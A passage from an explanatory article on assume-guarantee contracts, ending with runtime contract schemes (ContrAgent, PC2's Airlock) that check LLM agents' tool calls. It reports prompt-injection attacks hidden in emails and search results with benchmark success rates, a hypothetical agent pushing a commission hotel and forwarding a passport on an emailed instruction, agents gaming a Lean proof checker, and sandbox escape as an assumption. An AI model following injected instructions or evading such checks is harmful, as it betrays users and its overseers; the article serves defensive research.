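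Abadi and Lamport prove that the contracts of any number of components together establish a contract (A, G) for the whole system if two conditions hold. First, A and the safety parts of the components' guarantees must together imply each component's assumption. Second, A and the full guarantees must together imply G, and the safety part of G must hold for one step longer than A does. The guarantees can include liveness properties, but in practice the assumptions cannot, because safety properties must imply them.

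Other rules do cover liveness assumptions. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Stark proposed a rule for liveness properties that do not depend on one another circularly, and McMillan introduced one for circular reasoning. However, *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several sound rules cannot prove every true statement about a pair of components, and that they typically miss liveness properties.

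### Agreeing on contracts that fit

Two makers also need contracts that match. *Assume-Guarantee Distributed Synthesis* (Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that negotiates them. In its example, two devices must each send one packet over a shared bus within a few cycles. If both write in the same cycle, the bus rejects both packets. It is not enough for each device to assume that the other will eventually send its packet, because they might keep colliding or keep waiting for each other.

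The algorithm first finds that device 1 needs device 2 to stay silent after the second cycle. Device 2 can meet this requirement if device 1 stays silent during the second cycle. Device 1 can still send its packet later, so the negotiation ends there. Each contract states only when a device must be silent, so either maker can replace its controller without consulting the other, as long as the new one satisfies the contract. The method handles only safety contracts and may never finish, because no algorithm can solve the general problem.

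### Handing an assumption to the next firm

Many suppliers build components before they know who will buy them. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier documents its assumptions about the context and delivers them with the component and its safety evidence. The integrator, the firm that builds the component into a vehicle, must validate the assumptions for that vehicle.

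Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*, apply this to a wheel loader that can travel at 70 km/h but must not move its loading arm when travelling faster than 20 km/h. A reusable component moves the arm automatically to a set position. To argue that the loader is safe, its maker needs evidence that the component keeps its contract, which the supplier can provide, and evidence that the loader meets the contract's assumptions, which only the loader's maker can provide.

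Like the platoon cars, the component comes with both strong and weak contracts. When checking a particular loader, the tool can leave out the weak contracts whose assumptions that loader does not meet. The result is valid only for that design. In the loader that Sljivo and colleagues studied, the arm's stop position is fixed, but on other machines the operator can change it. If the maker later makes the position adjustable, different weak contracts may apply, and someone has to repeat the check.

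An assumption can get lost at any handover. For Ariane 5, the limit on horizontal velocity was not in the specification that came with the reused unit. An assumption can also get lost after an integrator has properly discharged it. Suppose the arm component assumes that the reported ground speed is correct, and the loader's maker confirms this for the tyres it fits. The speed sensor counts wheel turns, so if an owner later fits tyres 10% larger in diameter, the loader travels at 22 km/h when the sensor reads 20, and the arm can still move. The supplier and the maker both did their work correctly, but nobody told the owner about the assumption.

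### Whose fault was it?

If a system fails, its contracts can help identify the component responsible. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) gives each contract one of three values. A contract is ACTIVE if its assumption and guarantee both hold, IDLE if its assumption fails, and FAIL if its assumption holds but its guarantee does not. The component responsible is one whose contract is FAIL.

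One of their examples has two components in a row, here called P and Q. P assumes that its input x is between 0 and 2, and guarantees an output y such that x + y ≤ 3. Q assumes that y ≤ 5, and guarantees an output z such that y + 2z ≥ 6. Since y is at most 3 − x, it follows that 2z ≥ 6 − y ≥ 3 + x, so the whole system guarantees z ≥ (3 + x)/2. Suppose that a log shows x = 1 and z = 1.5. The system should have delivered at least 2, and the logged value of y shows what went wrong:

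| Logged value of y | P's contract | Q's contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ACTIVE (1 + 2 = 3) | FAIL (2 + 3 = 5) |
| 3 | FAIL (1 + 3 = 4) | ACTIVE (3 + 3 = 6) |
| 6 | FAIL (1 + 6 = 7) | IDLE (6 is above 5) |

In a large system, a log may contain many errors unrelated to the failure. When the researchers' tool computes the system's contract, it therefore records which component assumptions and guarantees it used to derive each system guarantee. Engineers then have to check only those. The method needs a contract for every component and a log that includes y, and it misses a faulty component whose fault has not yet broken a system guarantee.

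The method starts from a failure that occurred even though the system's own assumptions held. If x had been 3, P's contract would have been IDLE whatever P did, and the system would have guaranteed nothing. Firms can therefore use the contracts they signed to assign blame among themselves, but when the outside world breaks an assumption, there may be no component at fault.

*Who is to Blame?* (Ahrendt, Henrio and Oortwijn, 2019) builds the distinction into monitors that run with the system. In its example, customers of a bank must log in before they withdraw money, and the server and client have separate monitors. The server's monitor enters a state called "my fault" if the server accepts a login from a customer who is already logged in, and "not my fault" if a client tries to withdraw without logging in. The server's developers have to rule out only the "my fault" failures, and only until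 a client breaks the protocol.

Two monitors can disagree even when neither firm falsifies its records. Suppose a customer logs in, the server restarts and loses its list of logged-in customers, and the customer then withdraws money. The server's monitor records that the server is not at fault. The client's monitor still lists the customer as logged in and records no error, so neither firm's log shows that firm at fault. Ahrendt and colleagues show how monitors can exchange messages, which could reveal the mismatch, but both firms would have to install compatible monitors and accept each other's records.

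### Partners that learn

Contracts are harder to keep when a component changes through learning. Bychkov (2026), in *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms*, requires each contract to hold throughout learning, not just for one fixed version of the system. In the model, each drone adjusts its controller every 10 to 100 ms, the swarm updates its coordination every 1 to 10 s, and a strategic layer adapts every 10 to 100 s. When the drones learn, the coordination layer's input data change, even if nothing outside the swarm does.

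Bychkov's contracts limit the size of each update and forbid any change in how a drone's controller responds to dangerous situations. Small updates can still add up to a large change. If a drone may change its parameters by at most 0.001 every 10 ms, it can change them by up to 1 during a 10 s coordination cycle. He proves that the total error stays bounded under his conditions, and his calculations suggest that breaking even one condition can let it grow without limit. The results come from mathematics and numerical examples, not from tests on flying drones. They also depend on a designer who can set the learning rates at all three levels, and a factory can't set them for its seller's AI agent.

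Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguish three settings for AI agents by how much governance they share. If one organisation runs every agent, it can change any of them. If several organisations agree on common rules, each can still control only its own agents. On the open internet, the other side may have agreed to nothing. (Software can also enforce a contract on an agent that nobody trusts, which the next section discusses.)

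Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that few have so far deliberately connected agents to one another, and that firms give customer-facing agents narrow tasks with strict limits. These choices make contracts easier to write because fewer kinds of message pass between the systems.

Reid and colleagues also point out that some failures emerge from the interaction between agents and have no single faulty step. In such cases, every component's contract can be ACTIVE even though the outcome is harmful, if no guarantee for the whole system excludes the harm.

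### Where the terms run out

A seller's agent can also meet every term of a contract and still work against the buyer. If the contract lists only price, quantity and date, the seller can meet all three with parts that wear out in a month. The buyer could add a term on durability, but the contract will still leave something else out.

Economists call such contracts incomplete. The parties cannot foresee every situation, it may cost too much to describe the ones they do foresee, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract. In its example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract mentioned only boxes, because law and custom supply the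 missing term. The robot has only its reward, so it may knock the vase over.

An assume-guarantee contract has the same problem as the robot, since it requires nothing outside A. Institutions fill some of the gaps in a legal contract. Courts add terms that the parties left out. For example, under many countries' sales laws, a seller who knows what the buyer needs the parts for must usually supply parts fit for that purpose. Regulators impose terms that the parties cannot drop, such as the UN rules on lane-keeping. Insurers pay for losses that no term covers, as long as the losses do not all happen at once.

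These institutions mostly act after the harm. By the time a court awards the factory damages for the faulty parts, the production line has already stopped. The award changes who bears the loss but does not undo the failure of the guarantee.

The prospect of paying damages can make a seller more careful, but it may not be enough to prevent cheating. Suppose a seller can gain €40,000 by shipping poor parts, a court would award €100,000, and the buyer has a 30% chance of detecting and proving the breach. The seller's expected cost is then €30,000, so cheating pays. To deter the seller, the buyer's chance would have to exceed 40%, or 80% if the seller had only €50,000 to lose. Damages also deter only people and firms. Reid and colleagues note that liability and dismissal do not deter an AI agent, and they want an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent.

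It may be impossible to settle how much blame each party deserves. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) studies groups in which people and AI agents influence each other's decisions. It requires that a party bear responsibility only if it contributed to the outcome, that its share not exceed what it could foresee, that at least one party's share be substantial, and that the shares add up to the whole. In the paper's model, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individual parties can meet all four conditions once the AI agents are autonomous enough. Capping each share at what the party could foresee can prevent the shares from adding up to the whole. If a person could foresee 30% of an outcome and an agent's operator 40%, nobody can be assigned the remaining 30%.

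Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem depends on their model, and they tested it only on simulated groups. They also mention a legal workaround, joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties without waiting for them to agree on their shares.

Some institutions do act before harm occurs. Exporters have long been reluctant to ship before they are paid, and buyers to pay before the goods ship. Banks resolve this deadlock with letters of credit. The buyer's bank promises to pay once the seller presents the agreed shipping documents, even if the buyer has changed its mind. The seller can then ship first because it relies on the bank instead of the buyer. But the bank checks only the documents, so the buyer still has to assume that they match the goods.

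## What do contracts for AI agents assume about the world?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, writes out its reasoning, and sometimes requests a tool call, which consists of a function name and its arguments, such as a refund of $50 on a given order. The reasoning alone changes nothing outside the program. An agent sends an email, moves money or deletes a file only when other software carries out a call, so a designer can put a check between the request and its execution.

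A contract can refer to an agent's tool calls, because each one is a short record with named fields. Nobody has a small, exact model of the neural network itself. The agent is the component, and its environment includes the user, the tools, and the people and companies behind the tools. The program that blocks the factory's orders above a spending limit enforces a one-line contract of this kind. Several proposals from 2026 go much further.

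### Contracts over a record of calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that records an agent's calls and their results and checks the record against contracts written in temporal logic. The formulas combine tests that a program can decide from the record, such as whether the agent has called a tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. The agent's actions determine some of these tests, and the environment determines the others, which concern tool results, the user's input and the caller's permissions. A contract's assumption may use only the tests that the environment determines, while its guarantee may use both kinds.

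One example is an agent that issues refunds. Its guarantee is roughly

(¬refund U approval) ∧ □(refund → amount ≤ $42)

The agent must obtain an approval, may not refund anything before then, and may never refund more than $42. If it has the approval and requests a $50 refund, the formula is false however the session continues. ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.

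At each step, a contract has one of three values, which ContrAgent derives from the four verdicts that monitors commonly use:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has permanently failed |
| FAIL | The guarantee has permanently failed, and the assumption has not |
| ACTIVE | Neither has happened so far |

An IDLE contract points to the environment and a FAIL contract to the agent, and ContrAgent reports the two separately. Graebener and colleagues also used the names IDLE, FAIL and ACTIVE to locate faults, but their ACTIVE meant that both the assumption and the guarantee held. In ContrAgent, ACTIVE can also mean that the agent still has something to do, such as confirm a refund to the customer. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of the missing confirmation, and the contract becomes FAIL if the agent still doesn't send it. Because the session ends, a liveness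 property gets a definite verdict.

A later event can still hide a violation. Suppose an unsupervised agent refunds $50 in the morning, and in the afternoon of the same session the policy service breaks the contract's assumption by sending an invalid authorisation. Scoring the finished record then gives a verdict of IDLE, so the refund does not count against the agent. Plain contracts had the same weakness with late messages. ContrAgent avoids it when it supervises the agent live, because it rejects the refund at the time.

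Whether an authorisation is "valid" is harder to check. ContrAgent can test whether it matches a pattern or contains the right account number. But an authorisation that a clerk granted by mistake looks the same as a correct one, so the contract stays ACTIVE and the refund goes through. ContrAgent can therefore attribute a failure to the environment only if the failure appears in the record. It also relies on the surrounding software to report events faithfully, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

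### What the benchmarks measured

Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's open-source software. They evaluated it on four public benchmarks. SOPBench simulates customer service in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a university, each with written rules that permit some tasks and forbid others. The table gives averages for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

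| How the rules apply to the agent | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 91% | 32% | none |
| The prompt contains them | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent enforces them | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, putting the rules in the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%. Its verdict depends on the record, not on how well the model follows instructions. However, the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks (68%).

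These figures depend on how good the list of rules is. The researchers also ran the contracts over 5,435 recorded sessions in which 23 models had done something forbidden, and the contracts caught 75% of them. Correcting the most influential test would have raised this share by only 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the missed quarter to gaps in what the contracts cover.

AgentDojo measures how agents behave when their assumption about who is instructing them is false. An attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a search result, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Without a defence, GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in 47.7% of cases. ContrAgent treats a value as untrusted if it came from a tool's output and the user never mentioned it, and blocks calls that would act on such a value unless the task legitimately involves it.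 This cut the attackers' success rate to 11.1%, and the agent completed only one fewer ordinary task.

This result may be better than a deployment would achieve, for two reasons. The researchers replayed recorded sessions and counted an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, so the test doesn't show what the agent would have done next. They also took the list of legitimate recipients from the benchmark's description of each task, but real users rarely supply such a list. Contracts derived from recordings of the attacks cut the attack success rate to 0.79%, but the researchers tested them on those same attacks, so the figure doesn't predict how well they would stop new ones.

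Across all the replayed models, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious call. Some diverted the agent from its task, and others changed the answer it gave the user. In the rest, the attacker steered the agent into a call whose arguments were all legitimate values. ContrAgent had the same limit on a third benchmark, R-Judge. It identified 87% of the unsafe sessions among 571 records, and 97% of the sessions it flagged were unsafe, but the unsafe sessions it missed depended on the meaning of the text.

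Agents also make unchecked assumptions of their own. The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, scores customer-service agents on whether the database ends up in the right state. In 46% of the telecoms sessions that the benchmark counted as successful, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage. Its guess about the account led to the right outcome, so a test of outcomes alone would not reveal that it was guessing.

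Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome on all four attempts at between 25% and 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain, but never without breaking at least one rule. Most violations were of a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains with no violation on any attempt.

The contracts for τ²-bench cover 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They exclude rules that need facts from the benchmark's database. A rule that depends on whether a parcel has really been lost, for example, would be excluded.

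### A proof with every call

PC2, the scheme in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), requires an agent to supply, with every call, a machine-checkable proof that the call keeps the terms of an agreement. In the running example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Under their agreement, the agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

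The agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's €300 payment. In the example, the agent behaves badly and tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. The Airlock rejects the call. The agent has the hotel rated, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same 5. It then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900. When it follows an emailed instruction to send the passport to a stranger's address, the Airlock rejects that call too. Once the consulate has granted the visa and all three nights have bookings, the agent proves that the job is complete, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

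To decide whether a call may run, the Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Let s be the state of the records, v the part of them that the agent can see, and C the clauses. The tool's model D gives every state s′ that the records might pass through during the call, including changes that other people cause. The statement is

for every s that satisfies C and looks like v: D allows at least one s′, and every s′ that D allows satisfies C

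The proof for the Aurora booking is short because the commitments are €0 or €900 in every state the model allows, and the recorded rating is 8. No valid proof exists for the Belvedere because the statement is false. The Airlock never has to detect the commission or the attacker's email.

D must allow at least one s′ because, if a model allowed no outcome for some call, "every outcome satisfies C" would be vacuously true. PC2 rejects any call with no allowed outcome, which closes a gap like the one in plain contracts.

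Proofs also leave the agent more freedom than fixed rules do. A limit of €600 a night would protect the budget, but it would forbid one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which costs €1,900 in total. But the agent has to find a proof each time, and a safe call cannot run if the agent fails to find one.

Between calls, the Airlock has to keep the clauses true by itself. In another example, an agent runs computing jobs within a budget B. If the bill so far is b, the jobs cost at most r per minute, stopping them takes up to h minutes, and the Airlock waits p minutes between checks, it may wait only while

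b + r(p + h) ≤ B

With a budget of €100, a rate of €2 a minute, five minutes to stop and one minute between checks, the Airlock must step in once the bill exceeds €88. The €12 margin works like the longer following distance in the cruise example, and it is too small if the jobs can cost more than €2 a minute.

### Seven assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment of the contract, whatever the agent requests and whether it is careful, confused or malicious. They have checked their definitions and proofs in Lean, but they have not yet tried the scheme with real agents and report no measurements. The theorem rests on seven assumptions:

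| Assumption | In plain words | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | The checker never accepts a proof of a false statement | Proofs about the checking rules; several independent checkers |
| A2, coverage | The model of each tool allows every change to the records that can happen during a call | Proof for the Airlock's own code; tests and promises for outside services |
| A3, control | The Airlock starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and its own actions never break them | Proof, before the contract starts |
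| A4, execution | The Airlock runs as designed, and each call it runs is the one whose proof it checked | Inspection of the code; a hardware-backed report of which software is running |
| A5, fidelity | The records stay true of the world | Evidence about each service and the people behind it |
| A6, adequacy | If the records are true and the clauses hold, the parties have the protection they intended | Proof for the written definition of that protection; judgement about whether the definition is right |
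| A7, isolation | The agent can affect the world only through calls that the Airlock runs | Design of the sandbox; attempts to get out of it |

The proof is by induction. The clauses hold at the start because of A3. If they hold when a call begins, they hold throughout it, because the checked statement is true (A1), concerns this exact call (A4) and covers everything that can happen (A2). The Airlock's own actions also preserve them (A3). A5 and A6 extend the result from the records to the world, and A7 makes it hold regardless of which agent is inside.

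Only A3 can be settled entirely by proof, because it compares the Airlock's routine with models the parties have already written down. Tests can expose faults in A1 and A4. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring several checkers to agree, so that only one needs to be sound. That would not have stopped the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which passed two checkers. A sound checker also doesn't help if it checks the wrong statement. Agents have exploited a Lean proof submission system by changing the notation in which a statement was written, which is why the Airlock writes each statement itself.

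The other assumptions depend on facts outside the mathematics. A7 is about a particular computer and everything connected to it, and a test that finds no way out of a sandbox doesn't show that there is none. If the agent could pay for something by another route, the theorem would fail in one of several ways. Suppose it spends €500 without going through the Airlock. If the records miss the payment, they understate the spending and A5 is false. If the records include it but no tool's model allows for it, A2 is false. The designers could widen the models to include such payments, but then breaking the budget would be a possible outcome of every call. The agent could not prove that any call was within budget, so the family would be safe but would not get their trip.

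Isolation also has to cover the language model. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sees, so the parties have to decide whether it counts as a permitted recipient.

### When every proof is correct

The checker can accept every proof even when the records are false. Suppose the booking service sends an authentic confirmation for each of the three nights, and the hotel then gives the second night's room to someone else. The Airlock's records still show three confirmed nights and a visa. The agent uses these records to prove that the job is complete, the checker accepts the proof, and the Airlock pays the agency €300. The family learns at the reception desk that it has no room for the second night.

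Authentication does not help here because it establishes who sent the confirmation, not whether the hotel will honour it. The parties could define an entry in the record to mean only that the service issued a confirmation, so that the hotel's later conduct could not make the entry false. But true records would then no longer imply that the family has a room, so the same event would break A6 instead of A5.

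Payments can go wrong in the same way. The Airlock enters the limit of each payment in a ledger before it tells the payment company to proceed. If a_j is the amount charged under payment j, u_j the limit that the company applies and r_j the ledger entry, the argument needs

a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j

for every payment. Adding these up, the total charged is at most the total in the ledger, which the clauses keep within €2,000. The Airlock's code can ensure the second inequality, since it makes the entry first. Only the payment company can ensure the first.

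Suppose the three rooms cost €900, €500 and €500, so the ledger shows €1,900, and the payment company lets hotels charge up to 10% above the limit. The hotels could then take €2,090, even though the agent has proved that each payment keeps to the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues propose entering the limit plus the tolerance in the ledger. The first two rooms would then take up €1,540, and the agent could prove that the third payment keeps to the budget only if its limit were about €418 or less. This works only if someone has found out about the tolerance.

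A contract can also fail when its records are true, if its clauses omit a requirement. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. They suggest using AI systems to draft clauses and to search for unwanted outcomes that the clauses allow, so that the parties can see them before signing. Nobody has evaluated this approach yet.

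### The expert's verdict

No formula states whether a hotel suits a family. For such questions, PC2 has the parties appoint an "expert", a procedure they fix when they sign, such as a particular language model with a particular prompt. In the travel example, the expert rates hotels from photographs and reviews, and its verdict counts as the truth. The Airlock records each answer and returns it whenever someone asks about the same hotel with the same evidence, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a rating of 7.

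This replaces a question about the hotel with a question about the record, which the Airlock can answer with certainty. But a hotel can still write its description to impress the expert, so the room might face a motorway even if a proof that its recorded rating is at least 7 is correct. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing proposed experts on borderline and deceptive examples and fixing what evidence they receive. These tests measure the expert's errors only on the examples chosen, and a hotel that learns the model and prompt has the same advantage as the attacker with a copy of the detector.

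### Who answers for the rest

Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to go through the remaining assumptions before signing and to mark how they deal with each. In the travel contract, the result might look like this:

| Treatment | Example |
|---|---|
| Proof | The Airlock enters each payment in the ledger before making it |
| Assigned responsibility | The payment company answers for keeping charges within their limits |
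| Mitigation | The Airlock compares each confirmation's dates and price with the request |
| Accepted risk | The clauses may leave out something that the family wants |

If the payment company changes its tolerance, the parties can use such a list to find which proofs relied on the old tolerance and which contracts need a new check. But somebody has to notice the change first, as with the bank that redefines "credited".

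Ciliberto and colleagues make explicit that naming someone to answer for a failure is not evidence that the failure won't happen. They suggest that a contract might pay an automatic refund if the payment company's statements show charges above the limit. But the refund would be another tool, with its own model and records to trust, and it would only work for failures that appear in some record. The Airlock has no record of the hotel giving away the room, so the family would need other evidence or would have to accept the risk when it signs.

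Almost all of PC2's guarantees are safety properties. The exception is the deadline, which guarantees some progress. If the contract has started and the agent has not finished, the Airlock begins closing the contract and refunding the €300 within 30 days of signing. The theorem covers only the start of the refund, which the payment company still has to complete.

### What other schemes take for granted

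Ciliberto and colleagues present PC2 as a development of Guaranteed Safe AI in which the world model needs to cover only the quantities that a contract mentions. Other schemes from 2026 offer weaker guarantees under weaker assumptions. According to Ciliberto and colleagues' comparison, Alignment Contracts, by David and colleagues, uses a restricted language for permitted actions, budgets and disclosures, in which a program can always decide whether an action complies. A machine-checked theorem shows that the monitor enforces the contract on any agent, provided that it identifies events correctly and the agent cannot bypass it. The guarantee covers events but not the content of permitted messages, so an agent could still disclose a secret in an email it is allowed to send.

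Agent Contracts, by Ye and Tan, sets budgets and deadlines for agents. It can block the next call but can't stop the current one from overrunning, so an agent with €10 left can start a call that costs €25. PC2 would require a proof that the call costs at most €10, which is possible only if the tool's model includes a reliable upper limit on the price.

Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, propose contracts for agents that design components. They consider a warehouse robot whose software is complete except for the controller that sets its speed and direction, which a language model will write. The robot has to reach a dock and keep at least 0.40 m from a worker who crosses its path. Its perception software reports the worker's position accurately only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. If the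 task description mentions only the dock and the 0.40 m, the language model could write a controller that turns too quickly, so that the reported distance is safe while the true one is not. The controller would still pass unit tests that use a perfect stand-in for the perception software, because the stand-in is accurate at any turning speed.

The researchers therefore compute the task description from the other contracts. If the whole system has the contract (A₁, G₁) and the existing software has (A₂, G₂), both in saturated form, the missing component gets the contract

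(A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂))

which contract theory calls the quotient. The controller may assume that the system's surroundings behave as stated and that the existing software keeps its contract. In return, it must deliver the system's guarantee and also keep the existing software's assumption true, so the limit on turning speed appears in its task. The quotient is the least demanding contract that is certain to work. It deals with an endogenous assumption by making the component that could break it responsible for keeping it.

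Damera and colleagues test the approach in simulation, where one language model writes separate controllers from the computed contract, from the mission alone, and from a plain-language description. They first confirm that the existing software satisfies its contracts, then score each controller over complete runs using the simulator's true positions. They count a failure against a component only if its assumption had held until then.

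The quotient includes only assumptions written in the existing contracts. If the perception software also fails to detect people in low sun, and nobody has written that down, the language model will have no requirement about sunlight.
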